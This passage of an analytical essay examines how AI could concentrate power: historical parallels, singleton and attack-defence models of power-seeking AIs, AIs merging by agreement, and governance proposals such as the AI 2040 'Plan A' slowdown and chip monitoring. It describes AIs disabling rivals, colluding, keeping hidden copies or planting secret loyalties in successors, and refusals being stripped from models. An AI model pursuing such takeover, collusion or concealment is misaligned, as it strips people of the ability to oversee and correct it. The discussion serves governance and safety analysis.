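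Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly on atomic weapons while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy the capacity to make atomic weapons in any country it did not trust. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The American government adopted neither policy. NSC-68, a major strategy paper from 1950, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because it probably wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender.

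In the late 1940s the United States held back from using a large nuclear advantage, but that advantage was probably never decisive. According to the historian David Rosenberg, it had 9 atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, evidently without expecting an atomic attack on Moscow. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that it would not by itself bring surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

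A leader in AI might find it easier to stop its rivals than the United States would have when it alone had nuclear weapons. To keep its nuclear monopoly, the United States would have had to start a war and kill huge numbers of people soon after the worst war in history. A leader in AI might only have to corrupt a rival's training runs, which many officials would consider no worse than ordinary espionage. AI could also help it govern a defeated country, which a bomb could not do. Decent leaders might still refuse, but American restraint is weak evidence of what they would do when the action required was so much less drastic.

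The monopoly also shows how badly a leader can misjudge its lead. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one less than two months later. A leader that overestimates its lead in AI may wait too long to use its advantage, which would help preserve the balance, at least if the leader doesn't then panic.

### Bostrom's singleton hypothesis

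Nick Bostrom suggests that the balance will end sooner or later. His singleton hypothesis, from the 2005 essay in which he defined "singleton", is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form one.

One of his reasons is the long historical trend toward larger political units. People once lived in small bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation-states, and now they also have regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continues, it ends in a single world order. Technology might contribute, since better communication and surveillance make large territories easier to govern, and a breakthrough in AI could put one group far ahead. People might also create a singleton deliberately, to end arms races.

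The historical trend toward political consolidation is not clear-cut. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded and has 193 now, largely because colonial empires broke up. International institutions have grown too, but few can force a great power to do anything.

A stronger argument for the hypothesis is that a balance can end many times, while a singleton with good enough technology might never end. Suppose a balance has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing into a singleton each decade. It would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 21 per cent chance of lasting three centuries. If singletons also had a 5 per cent chance of breaking up each decade, the world would spend half its time under one in the long run. If surveillance and obedient AI cut the chance of a breakup to 0.1 per cent, that share would rise to 98 per cent.

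The figures are invented, and the asymmetry depends on a singleton being as stable as Bostrom thinks it could be. A balance also need not collapse eventually if the risk of collapse falls fast enough. If the risk were 5 per cent in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the balance would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever. The risk could fall in a similar way if independent powers spread out in space. The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that space warfare over long distances would mostly favour the defender, so a power that had settled a distant region would be very hard to remove. But he also notes that one AI could prevent this by stopping its rivals from leaving Earth.

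### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modeled how the balance might fail at the start. The polarity problem, as they call it, is whether one AI or several will end up in charge. Their model concerns AI systems that seek power for themselves, though much of it would apply to a government or company using an obedient AI.

The simplest version has two AI systems, a leader and a follower that begins development after a lag, L. Each takes a time T to become able to plan an attack or a defence. The leader then needs a further time A to prepare its attack, and the follower needs a further time D to prepare its defence. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence ready, and a completed defence always works.

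The leader can attack at time T + A. The follower's defence is ready at time L + T + D. So the leader wins if

A < L + D.

Because the follower starts later, its defence must take less time to prepare than the attack, by more than the length of the lag. If the lag is three months and the defence takes one month, the follower survives only if the attack takes more than four months.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with probabilities. If the lag averages 60 days with a standard deviation of 3, and the attack time averages 6 days and the defence time 3 days, each with a standard deviation of 1, the leader is almost certain to win. If the lag averages 15 days and the attack time 30, both with a standard deviation of 3, with the defence time unchanged, the leader's chance falls to about 0.3 per cent.

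T has dropped out of the formula, so the model implies that it doesn't matter how quickly AI develops or whether progress speeds up. Bostrom disagrees, because he expects accelerating progress to widen the gap between projects. The disagreement comes from the model's assumption that only timing matters. If a leader with 13 times the follower's capability could break a defence that would hold against an equal, the pace of progress would matter a great deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that dropping the assumption would change this result.

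They argue provisionally that the leader has good odds in the simple version, because small investments in cyberwarfare tend to favour the attacker. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that acquiring the means to resist domination usually takes less time than acquiring the means to dominate. That would make D smaller than A, but the follower needs the difference to exceed the lag.

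A second version lets the AIs choose whether to fight. The leader compares the value of winning, V, the value of a failed attack, F, and the value of leaving the follower alone, N. It attacks if its chance of winning is greater than (N − F)/(V − F). If winning is worth 100, leaving the follower alone 60 and a failed attack 0, the leader should attack only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. If a failed attack is worth 50, because there would be little retaliation, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. The follower should nearly always prepare a defence, since losing everything is much worse than wasting some effort.

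Two further changes make the balance more likely to last. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because someone else may already be preparing an attack. And an AI with many rivals has to beat all of them to take control. If it had a 90 per cent chance of beating each one, independently of the others, it would have a 59 per cent chance of beating five and a 35 per cent chance of beating ten.

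However, having many rivals may offer less protection than this. Rivals that used the same chips or operating systems could all fall to the same attack. The model also treats the contest as a single round, but an attacker can take on its rivals one at a time. Qin beat six rivals this way, and each victory left it stronger for the next.

Because of the uncertainty result, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would like AIs to know less about one another's capabilities. This conflicts with most proposals for deterrence and arms control, which rely on the powers knowing more so that they can recognise a threat and strike bargains. Which approach is right depends on whether bargains would hold, and the model assumes that the leader would break them.

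### One dominant AI or many

In January 2026 Millidge tentatively concluded that a world with many AIs is more likely than one dominated by a single AI. To dominate, one AI would have to improve itself much faster than its rivals could catch up. If training a successor takes three to six months, as he says is common today, a leader three months ahead would complete at most one round of improvement. It would then have to use its intelligence to become dominant before its rivals caught up. Millidge thinks elections and markets are too slow, and that a cyberattack on rival projects is the most obvious quick method.

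Even without a sudden victory, a bigger AI could outgrow its rivals, as a bigger economy could. Human organisations eventually suffer from their size, because departments pursue their own interests and information travels slowly. Copies of one AI might share aims and exchange information far faster than people can talk, so an AI might keep benefiting from scale long after a company or an empire would stop. Wohlforth and colleagues found a weaker form of this advantage in empires that could govern their conquests.

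Millidge expects coalitions to prevent the largest AI from taking over. He draws on empire-building strategy games, where a player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually extends that lead and wins. Human opponents, however, notice the threat and ally against the leader, and the game often settles into two evenly matched blocs. AIs that understood the danger could also ally against the largest one.

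Qin's rivals eventually understood the danger too, but some of them helped Qin anyway. Millidge acknowledges that balancing works better in games than in history, because players can communicate instantly and care mostly about winning. AIs might communicate as easily as players do, but they might value things other than winning, such as a guaranteed share of resources. The leading power could then bribe them, as Qin bribed the king of Chu.

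People disagree about whether one dominant AI or many AIs would be better for humans. With many AIs, a mistake in the first one's aims need not be fatal, because its makers could learn from the mistake and other AIs could contain that AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly argue that if each AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant AI would probably not share them, but a large population would include many AIs that did. This assumes that each AI's chance is independent, but AIs trained by similar methods might all share the same flaw. Millidge also worries that competition would slowly favour AIs that devoted no resources to human welfare, so a balance among AIs could last while people lost any part in it.

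### Merging by agreement

Competing powers could also unite without any of them winning. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses the possibility that they would do this by treaty after AI had arrived. Wei Dai, who has written about AI and cooperation for many years, suggested in 2019 that AIs might go further and merge.

Suppose two AIs control the world's resources, worth 100 in total. A war between them would destroy 20, and the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning what remains. The first can therefore expect 48 from fighting and the second 32. Merging would destroy nothing, so both gain from any deal that gives the first between 48 and 68. Splitting the 20 they save equally would give the first 58 and the second 42. They would then design a new AI committed to that division, check the design together, transfer their factories, chips and weapons to it in stages, and shut themselves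 down.

States rarely agree to give up their independence because neither side can be sure the other will keep its promises, which is known as the commitment problem. Handing control to a new AI that neither side could alter would solve this, since neither could then break the agreement. AIs might give up their independence more easily than governments, because an AI that cares only about results has no reason to mind who achieves them.

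The two sides would need to choose the terms carefully. If the new AI maximised a weighted average of their aims, and one side's aims took fewer resources to satisfy, it might devote nearly everything to those aims and leave the other side with almost nothing. Agreeing on fixed shares of resources would avoid this, but it would also rule out some trades that both sides would like.

Checking the successor's design is the hardest step at present. No one can reliably read a model's aims from its parameters, and an AI could keep a hidden copy of itself or plant a secret loyalty in the successor. More capable AIs might solve this by building the successor from simpler parts that both understand. Until they do, a merger would require trust that rivals lack.

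A merged AI would be a single actor by the same test as a coalition of governments, because nobody inside it could refuse to comply. Unlike a conquest, a merger would guarantee each side a share, and neither would get its way on everything. A looser union would leave more of the competition in place. Kaufman and colleagues describe how ancient republics sometimes formed confederations against larger enemies, but the members stayed independent and so still had trouble getting one another to contribute.

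Mergers make it harder to rely on a balance among AIs, since rival systems could reach an agreement, as the American and Chinese military AIs do in Cotra's scenario. The agreement would protect people only if the AIs' makers had made sure it covered people's interests, either by building AIs that truly served those interests or by keeping enough power to insist on them.

### If mass destruction became cheap

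Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) concerns danger from the weakest powers, rather than from the strongest ones discussed so far. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by heating sand in a microwave oven. A few people in every large population want to kill as many others as they can, and no government could have stopped them all. If a million people had the means to destroy a city, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one city was destroyed that year.

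Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, no one can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. To leave it, states would need policing good enough to stop almost every attempt to cause devastation. They would also need some form of global governance, because one country that refused to police its own people would endanger everyone. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a device that everyone wears at all times, with cameras and microphones monitored by AI.

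He doesn't claim to know that there is a black ball, and he knows that such a system could serve a tyrant. The system threatens the balance of power because the powers might build it together, for good reasons, and so create the means of total control. Separate national systems under a treaty would be safer in this respect, but someone would have to deal with countries that refused to join, and whoever did so would gain power over all of them.

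In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed speeding up protective technologies so that the world can survive dangerous inventions without a global police force. He calls this d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. His examples include air filters and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs indoors, early detection of new diseases, software whose security a computer can prove, and tools that help people judge what is true online. Such technologies protect whoever installs them, and most are of little use for dominating others.

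### Whether defence can keep pace

Cybersecurity gives some reason to think that heavy investment eventually favours the defender. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, whose work Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on, argue that investment tends to help attackers at first and defenders later. If a program has ten flaws, for example, the attacker succeeds by finding any flaw that the defender has missed.

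| Attacker's chance of finding each flaw | Defender's chance of finding each flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |
| 99% | 90% | 65% |

When both sides are bad at finding flaws, attacks are rare. As both improve, attacks become almost certain to succeed, then become rare again once the defender finds nearly every flaw. The last row shows that if the defender's AI is slightly worse, most attacks succeed even at a high level of skill. Defenders also have to get repairs to users after finding a flaw. An open-weight model broke into Firefox by exploiting flaws whose repairs users hadn't yet received.

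Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December. AI might shorten the design stage further, but that was already the fastest part. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps look more promising because they work against germs that nobody has identified yet, though people would have to install them in most of the world's buildings before an attack.

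In 2026, the alignment researcher Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it debated online whether it would be worse for a few people to control obedient superintelligent AI or for many people to have it. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, revising them in response to each other, and published the final versions side by side.

cousin_it thinks that the ability to threaten the whole world is a receding target. A small group with AI in 2040 might be able to do things that would have overwhelmed the world of 2020, but it would face the defences of 2040. If someone made a virus in a basement, other people's AI would work on a cure. Police drones would shoot down assassins' drones, and intelligence agencies would detect anything as large as a nuclear weapon. In the discussion that followed, cousin_it added that only powerful states can build nuclear weapons even now, and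 that powerful states could kill a large share of humanity as long ago as the Mongol conquests.

Herd answers that defence would have to win against every new kind of attack. He doubts that it would, because AI could help people invent weapons no one has thought of or build an even more powerful AI. One commenter objects that relying on defence is a bet that no catastrophic weapon within reach of a small group will ever favour the attacker. Herd thinks that only near-total surveillance could prevent such attacks, and that whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power that spreading AI was supposed to avoid.

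Each of them is right about a different danger. To destroy civilisation, an attacker needs only one weapon that defenders can't stop, so defence has to work in every domain. cousin_it partly concedes this, allowing that someone might discover a way to hold the world hostage with a machine in a basement. Taking over the world is much harder, because the attacker has to overcome everyone else's defences, survive afterwards and then govern, while stronger actors with better AI try to stop it. That task is a receding target for a small group, but not for a leading power whose AI is better than everyone else's.

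Herd concludes, as few others do, that it would be less risky for one person or a small group to control superintelligence. He believes that most people wish others well, that rulers have behaved badly mostly because they feared rivals, and that a ruler with nothing to fear would become kinder over time. He puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 per cent. cousin_it points to King Leopold II, who treated his Belgian subjects well and his Congolese subjects atrociously, and infers that people suffer most where the difference in power is greatest.

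Both would prefer that nobody build such AI yet, or that it follow human morality instead of anyone's orders. Herd would also let the public have AI that is dangerous in ordinary ways, unless it could help someone take over or cause a global catastrophe. That leaves a practical disagreement about when to restrict access, which the companies and governments that already have the strongest models will probably settle.

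## Proposals for preventing or shortening a moment of total control

The companies and governments with the strongest models could also limit their own power, or one another's. Such limits might prevent a moment of total control, shorten it, or only change who holds the power. They need someone to enforce them and a way to deal with anyone who cheats.

### Slowing down by agreement

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A" that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The group, which also produced *AI 2027*, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes one author as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on Planned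 Obsolescence, describes the plan as basically an arms control deal.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, explained the terms in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Both countries would ban intelligence explosions. Developers would publish what they do in the data centres where they train models, though conversations with customers would stay private. Companies in many countries could then catch up with the leaders. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. Each country would regulate its own companies while everyone else watched, so there would be no world regulator.

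Monitoring would depend on chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, points out that frontier AI needs huge computing resources, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments could put inspectors in the few factories that make AI chips and trace older chips through customer records. The AI Futures Project thinks the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They would then move these chips to data centres that the other side's auditors could visit. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop, and Kokotajlo expects it to add 1 per cent or less to the cost of a new data centre.

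A country could still build a secret project with the remaining chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so a project with 1.5 per cent as many chips as the open projects would take about 19 times as long. If the open projects could get from automated research to superintelligence in a year, the secret one would need about 19 years, though it could save time by copying what they published. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who expects a small secret project to succeed within two years should also expect today's companies to succeed within months. That makes a deal more urgent but no easier to enforce.

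The deal would prevent a moment of total control for as long as it held. Without an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead stays small, and published research helps followers close it. But *Introducing Plan A* doesn't assume the deal could last fifty years. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal after it had operated for little more than two years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on hardware small enough to hide. The plan is therefore to pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and put vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment.

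The scenario's authors estimate a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A. Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments do adopt it.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a more modest proposal, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). They asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would make compliance with a deal easier to check, but they wouldn't slow anyone down until governments agreed to use them.

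In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlines a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each new model took three months to build, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations a year from four to two. Every company under the law would face the same wait, so the leader would stay the same number of months ahead, but each month would bring less progress.

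Foreign companies wouldn't have to wait, so a Chinese developer three months behind could catch up during a single 90-day pause, unless it depended on copying the Americans. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese companies largely do depend on this, so slowing American companies is the best way to slow them. He now wishes that Plan A had begun with American regulation, followed by an invitation to China to match it. He suggests, for example, requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training, which he guesses would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent.

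A national law shortens a company's moment of total control by giving outsiders time to notice and react. It does less to constrain a head of government, who would appoint the officials able to block training and might exempt a government project. Kokotajlo wants Congress or the courts to oversee those decisions. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, instead criticized Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

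### What happens if someone breaks the deal

Plan A holds back software while chips keep accumulating. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's own estimates to calculate how much faster an intelligence explosion would be if the deal collapsed.

| Year of collapse | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed relative to 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
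|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | less than a day |

A cheat could also start using every published technique that the two governments had banned as too dangerous. So if the deal failed, the moment of total control could come much more suddenly than if nobody had tried to make a deal.

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which American and Chinese chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the other country. As a cruder safeguard, the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the other side could seize or destroy them without attacking its rival's home territory.

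Forethought argues that fear of retaliation would stop a country from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would respond by destroying the punisher's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, which the name recalls, that fear stops a country from attacking in the first place. Plan A also lets countries keep their older chips in storage, safe from destruction, and most of those are American. By Forethought's figures, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much after both sides had destroyed the chips outside storage, so China would fall further behind if it punished the Americans for cheating.

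Punishment also becomes more harmful each year to the country that orders it. Suppose that being dominated would do China 100 units of harm, and that destroying both countries' new data centres would prevent it. If this destruction did China 5 units of harm in 2031, China should order it whenever it saw more than a 5 per cent chance of being dominated. If it did 50 units of harm in 2039, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent.

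Kokotajlo accepts that a country might cheat, betting that the others won't carry out their threat to destroy the data centres. He answers that if they aren't frightened enough to do it, the danger can't be very great, and the world will have gained several years. But in 2039, China might put up with a 40 per cent chance of domination simply because stopping it would do too much damage. Kokotajlo also says that everyone has more reason to keep the deal as the harm from a collapse grows. That is true of countries that are content with the deal, but the same harm would make them reluctant to act against a country that has decided to cheat.

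A fast intelligence explosion would make cheating harder to detect and punish. If it took a week and inspectors needed several days to notice it, they might be too late. The cheat could copy its new AI elsewhere before losing its data centres. Forethought adds that the punisher would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might be most of the economy, because the cheat could otherwise rebuild quickly.

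Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. It also proposes a different kind of slowdown, in which governments ban new data centres and let software improve slowly. Anyone who cheated would have few spare chips and would need time to build more. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that spare compute could be used for safer but less efficient kinds of AI.

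Forethought is unsure which version is safer overall but would freeze chips first, because governments could easily allow more later, while few would agree to destroy chips they already had. The case for freezing chips is even stronger when the goal is to prevent total control, since the worst outcome is then an explosion that ends before anyone can respond.

### Keeping rivals level

A company in an intelligence explosion gets ahead by using its best model for research before anyone else has it. Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, suggests removing this advantage by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. Competitors could then use the leader's model for their own research, and the police and the army could use it to protect themselves from the company.

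This rule could prevent or at least shorten a company's moment of total control, but it would have to be detailed. A company could obey it on paper by charging an enormous price, or by selling a little access and keeping nearly all its chips for its own research. In a fast enough explosion, even a delay of a few weeks between internal use and sale would matter. Cotra says that a third party would have to verify compliance, and a national law would not bind foreign companies.

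Cotra's rule would also stop companies from using models that are too dangerous to sell. Axios has reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI think their strongest models are unsafe to release. Those companies couldn't use the models for research either, which would slow them down. The rule might also tempt them to release the models too early.

Cotra considers the more direct approach of making sure that several companies always have equally good AI. But a tighter race leaves less time for safety. A company with a six-month lead can spend five months on testing and still be first, which is impossible with a one-week lead. The sales rule would have the same drawback to some extent, because competitors could distil the model they bought to narrow the gap.

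In Plan A's scenario, governments decide that publicly available AI should be bad at AI research, so that fewer people can start an intelligence explosion. Cotra's rule would instead give every customer AI that is good at AI research. Her approach is better if the main danger is one company getting far ahead, and Plan A's is better if the main danger is that any of a hundred projects might lose control of its AI.

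### A single project run by several governments

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends that several democratic governments lead the first project to build AGI. It assumes that if this project is going to end up governing the world, who runs it matters more than how to hold it back. Company boards weren't designed to hold political power, and if one member government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The proposal would change who holds total control but would not prevent it.

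Forethought proposes fixing each country's share of the votes in advance. If votes depended on population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens, or by using artificial wombs and robots to raise children. Forethought also wants the shares to be weighted, because with one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. It admits that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations changed.

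The arrangement would also be temporary, since people could design a better world government later with AI's help. Forethought's model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the American member about 61 per cent of the votes. Permanent agreements replaced these in 1973 and capped any member's share at 40 per cent. The precedent is encouraging because the United States gave up its majority, though about three years later than planned. But control of superintelligence, unlike control of communications satellites, might let it defy everyone else.

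Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. The members would enforce the rules on one another. The country that hosts the computers would be the most likely to break the rules, since its soldiers could seize the machines. Giving every member its own copy of the AI and its own chips would prevent this, but any member could then leave and continue alone.

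Forethought recommends these features only if the first project may become a government. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concluded, with great uncertainty, that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good. A merger would remove the competitors most able to expose wrongdoing and would tie the project more closely to the US government. China would probably respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the technology. The merged project could have checks and balances, but Forethought had seen no plan that would stop it from ignoring them once it was powerful enough.

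The two conclusions are compatible. Suppose that with several separate projects there is a 10 per cent chance that one gains total control, and an 80 per cent chance that it then abuses its power. The overall risk of abuse is 8 per cent. A joint project with a 40 per cent chance of gaining total control and a 20 per cent chance of then abusing it would carry the same risk. So a joint project that is more likely to gain total control has to be much more trustworthy than the projects it replaces to keep the overall risk from rising.

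There is also a moral objection to creating such power at all, even for a decent international project. People who raise it compare the project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gave its owner enormous power and corrupted even people who wanted to do good. On this view, people behave fairly well partly because they depend on others with similar amounts of power, and those running a project that could overrule everyone would lose that reason to behave well. Everyone else would live at the project's mercy, which is bad even if it treats them well. The objection counts against treating a good constitution as a complete answer, and it is stronger if citizens never had a real chance to agree to the project. It doesn't prove that nobody should build such a project, because the alternatives might be worse.

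### AI that refuses to help

Cotra also proposes that companies train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training a model to do something else. If this worked, the leading project's AI wouldn't help the people who ran the project take over, which would prevent the moment of total control.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to do more than obey the law. Claude should refuse, as a soldier or an official might, to help anyone seize illegitimate power over society, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider how someone is gaining it, whether they will remain accountable, and whether they are acting openly.

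OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance is based mainly on faithfulness to human intent, within firm limits set by OpenAI, and human agency is one of its five values. A 2025 version said that OpenAI would not allow people to use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

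An AI that obeys the law is a better defence against a takeover by a company than by a government, which may be able to change the law or appoint the judges who interpret it. An AI that also judged legitimacy might resist a legal takeover, but the company that trained it would then be deciding what counts as legitimate. A government may refuse to buy such an AI, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic insisted on its limits.

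According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), nobody can yet train an AI to refuse reliably. Anyone who has a model's trained parameters can also remove its refusals cheaply. An inspector would therefore have to check every copy and make sure that the model wasn't helping to build a successor without the same limits. Even a perfectly behaved AI might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons without its help. A permanent limit would also be dangerous, because any mistake the developers made would be hard to correct.

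Companies currently choose who checks their models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Under Plan A, anyone could examine how a company trained its models, which Kokotajlo compares to reading the ingredients on a food label. This would make hidden loyalties much harder to train into the published models. But a company that cheated would use an unpublished copy, so outsiders would still need to know where all the chips were and what they were running.

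### A leader that binds itself

A country that expects to get far ahead might also promise not to use its power. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make such a promise believable, so that frightened rivals don't attack first. They see two main difficulties. Punishments that matter now might mean little to a country with overwhelming power, and its leaders or their aims might change.

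In the earlier bargaining example, a leader agreed to take 60 and give its rival 40, but could break the deal and take all 100 once its AI was ready. Patell and Guest's analysis implies that even an aggressive leader would keep such a deal if it would lose more by breaking it than the 40 it would gain. Just spending money to show good faith doesn't help, because an aggressive leader would spend it too and then dominate everyone.

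The penalty could come from assets that the leader leaves with a third party and loses if it breaks its word. Patell and Guest suggest chips, which the United States could keep in another country and use remotely. But it's hard to decide how many chips to leave there. A penalty of 50 would outweigh a gain of 40 from breaking the deal, but it would be far too small if AI made that gain ten times as large. A leader with superior weapons might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike its rival and the country holding the chips at the same moment.

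Another proposal is to build weapons that work only in response to an attack, which would remove the ability to dominate rather than punish its use. Such a weapon would have to detect an attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A missile that switched itself off in certain places would be simpler, since it would only have to detect its location. Rivals would still have to be sure that most of a country's weapons had these locks and that the country wasn't secretly building weapons without them.

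Penalties could be automatic. The Iran nuclear deal let any participant trigger the return of United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it. Britain, France and Germany did this in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so the sanctions still depended on countries being willing to enforce them.

Ordinary laws could help a little. Congress could insist on being consulted before any use of force, but it would have to word the law carefully. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A law with that wording might not cover an attack by AI-designed weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

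Most of these measures make the leader less likely to use a moment of total control, but don't remove it. They could still prevent a war, because rivals don't need complete reassurance. In the earlier example, where sabotage had a 5 per cent chance of escalation, it made sense only for a rival that put its chance of being dominated at 48 per cent or more. Promises that lowered the rival's estimate from 60 to 40 per cent would be enough to make sabotage not worthwhile, though a 40 per cent chance of domination would still be a poor result for everyone.

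### Whether the protector would become the ruler

There is a general argument that all such proposals must fail. Preventing total control requires a body that can defeat anyone who attempts it, but such a body can also make everyone obey. The protector would therefore have total control itself, and adding a second protector to watch the first would raise the same problem.

The argument depends on the protector being a single body. Under Plan A, the United States and China could each stop the other, but neither could give the other orders. Stopping a rival by destroying its data centres also doesn't let a country govern it, any more than destroying its cities would.

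A drawback of divided vetoes is that there is no set procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how AI might learn continually on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten until China's leader, Xi Jinping, agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that real agreements replace threats with procedures, and asks whether the plan is to hold a regular Cuban missile crisis. One of the plan's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, but that even this one is better than no deal.

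The critic also doubts that the United States and China could agree on a tie-breaker. If they did, a tie-breaker that could force both to comply would pose the danger described in the general argument. The plan avoids creating a ruler by leaving both powers able to refuse, but it might collapse for the same reason.

If one side needs the deal more, the other can exploit its veto. Suppose the American economy has a size of 100 and the Chinese economy 80, and that losing the new data centres would shrink the American economy by 40 per cent, to 60, and the Chinese economy by 20 per cent, to 64. China could then demand concessions by threatening to end the deal, or end it to get ahead. The critic expects both governments to foresee this and hesitate to sign.

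Vetoes also protect only the people who hold them. One commenter on the critique argued that for every plan to share power, there is a similar plan in which the participants keep the power for themselves, and that they would always prefer that one. The AI Futures Project has seen something like this in its tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In one of the ten or so games that began with a Plan A deal, developers aligned their AI successfully, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi, so neither man had total control but nobody else had any say.

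The commenter's argument goes too far, because conspirators must also trust one another not to take all the power. More veto holders would make a conspiracy harder. If each had a 20 per cent chance of refusing to join, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refused would be 36 per cent with two holders and 89 per cent with ten. But a veto is harder to give to ten countries than to two. Forethought points out that if Europe caught up, its data centres would have to be divided between places the United States could reach and places China could reach. The United States, acting alone, could then no longer stop Europe, and Europe and China might race ahead together.

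Time limits work only if someone can enforce them. A joint project that had become far stronger than its members' armies could extend its own mandate despite the treaty. A limit built into the hardware would be better. If chips stop working unless several countries renew the unlock codes, their owner has temporary power and can't extend it alone without breaking the locks or making other chips.

Mutual inspection comes closest to escaping the argument, because an inspector learns what others are doing without gaining the power to command them. But someone still has to act on what the inspectors find. Inspection can also strengthen governments against their own citizens. The critic notes that Plan A would let governments monitor most uses of AI at a time when people would rely on AI for nearly everything. By the critic's figures, about one chip in a million could serve users under a firm rule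 that nobody keeps their data. The author who replied thought surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete shutdown, and said the plan would still work with much more privacy.

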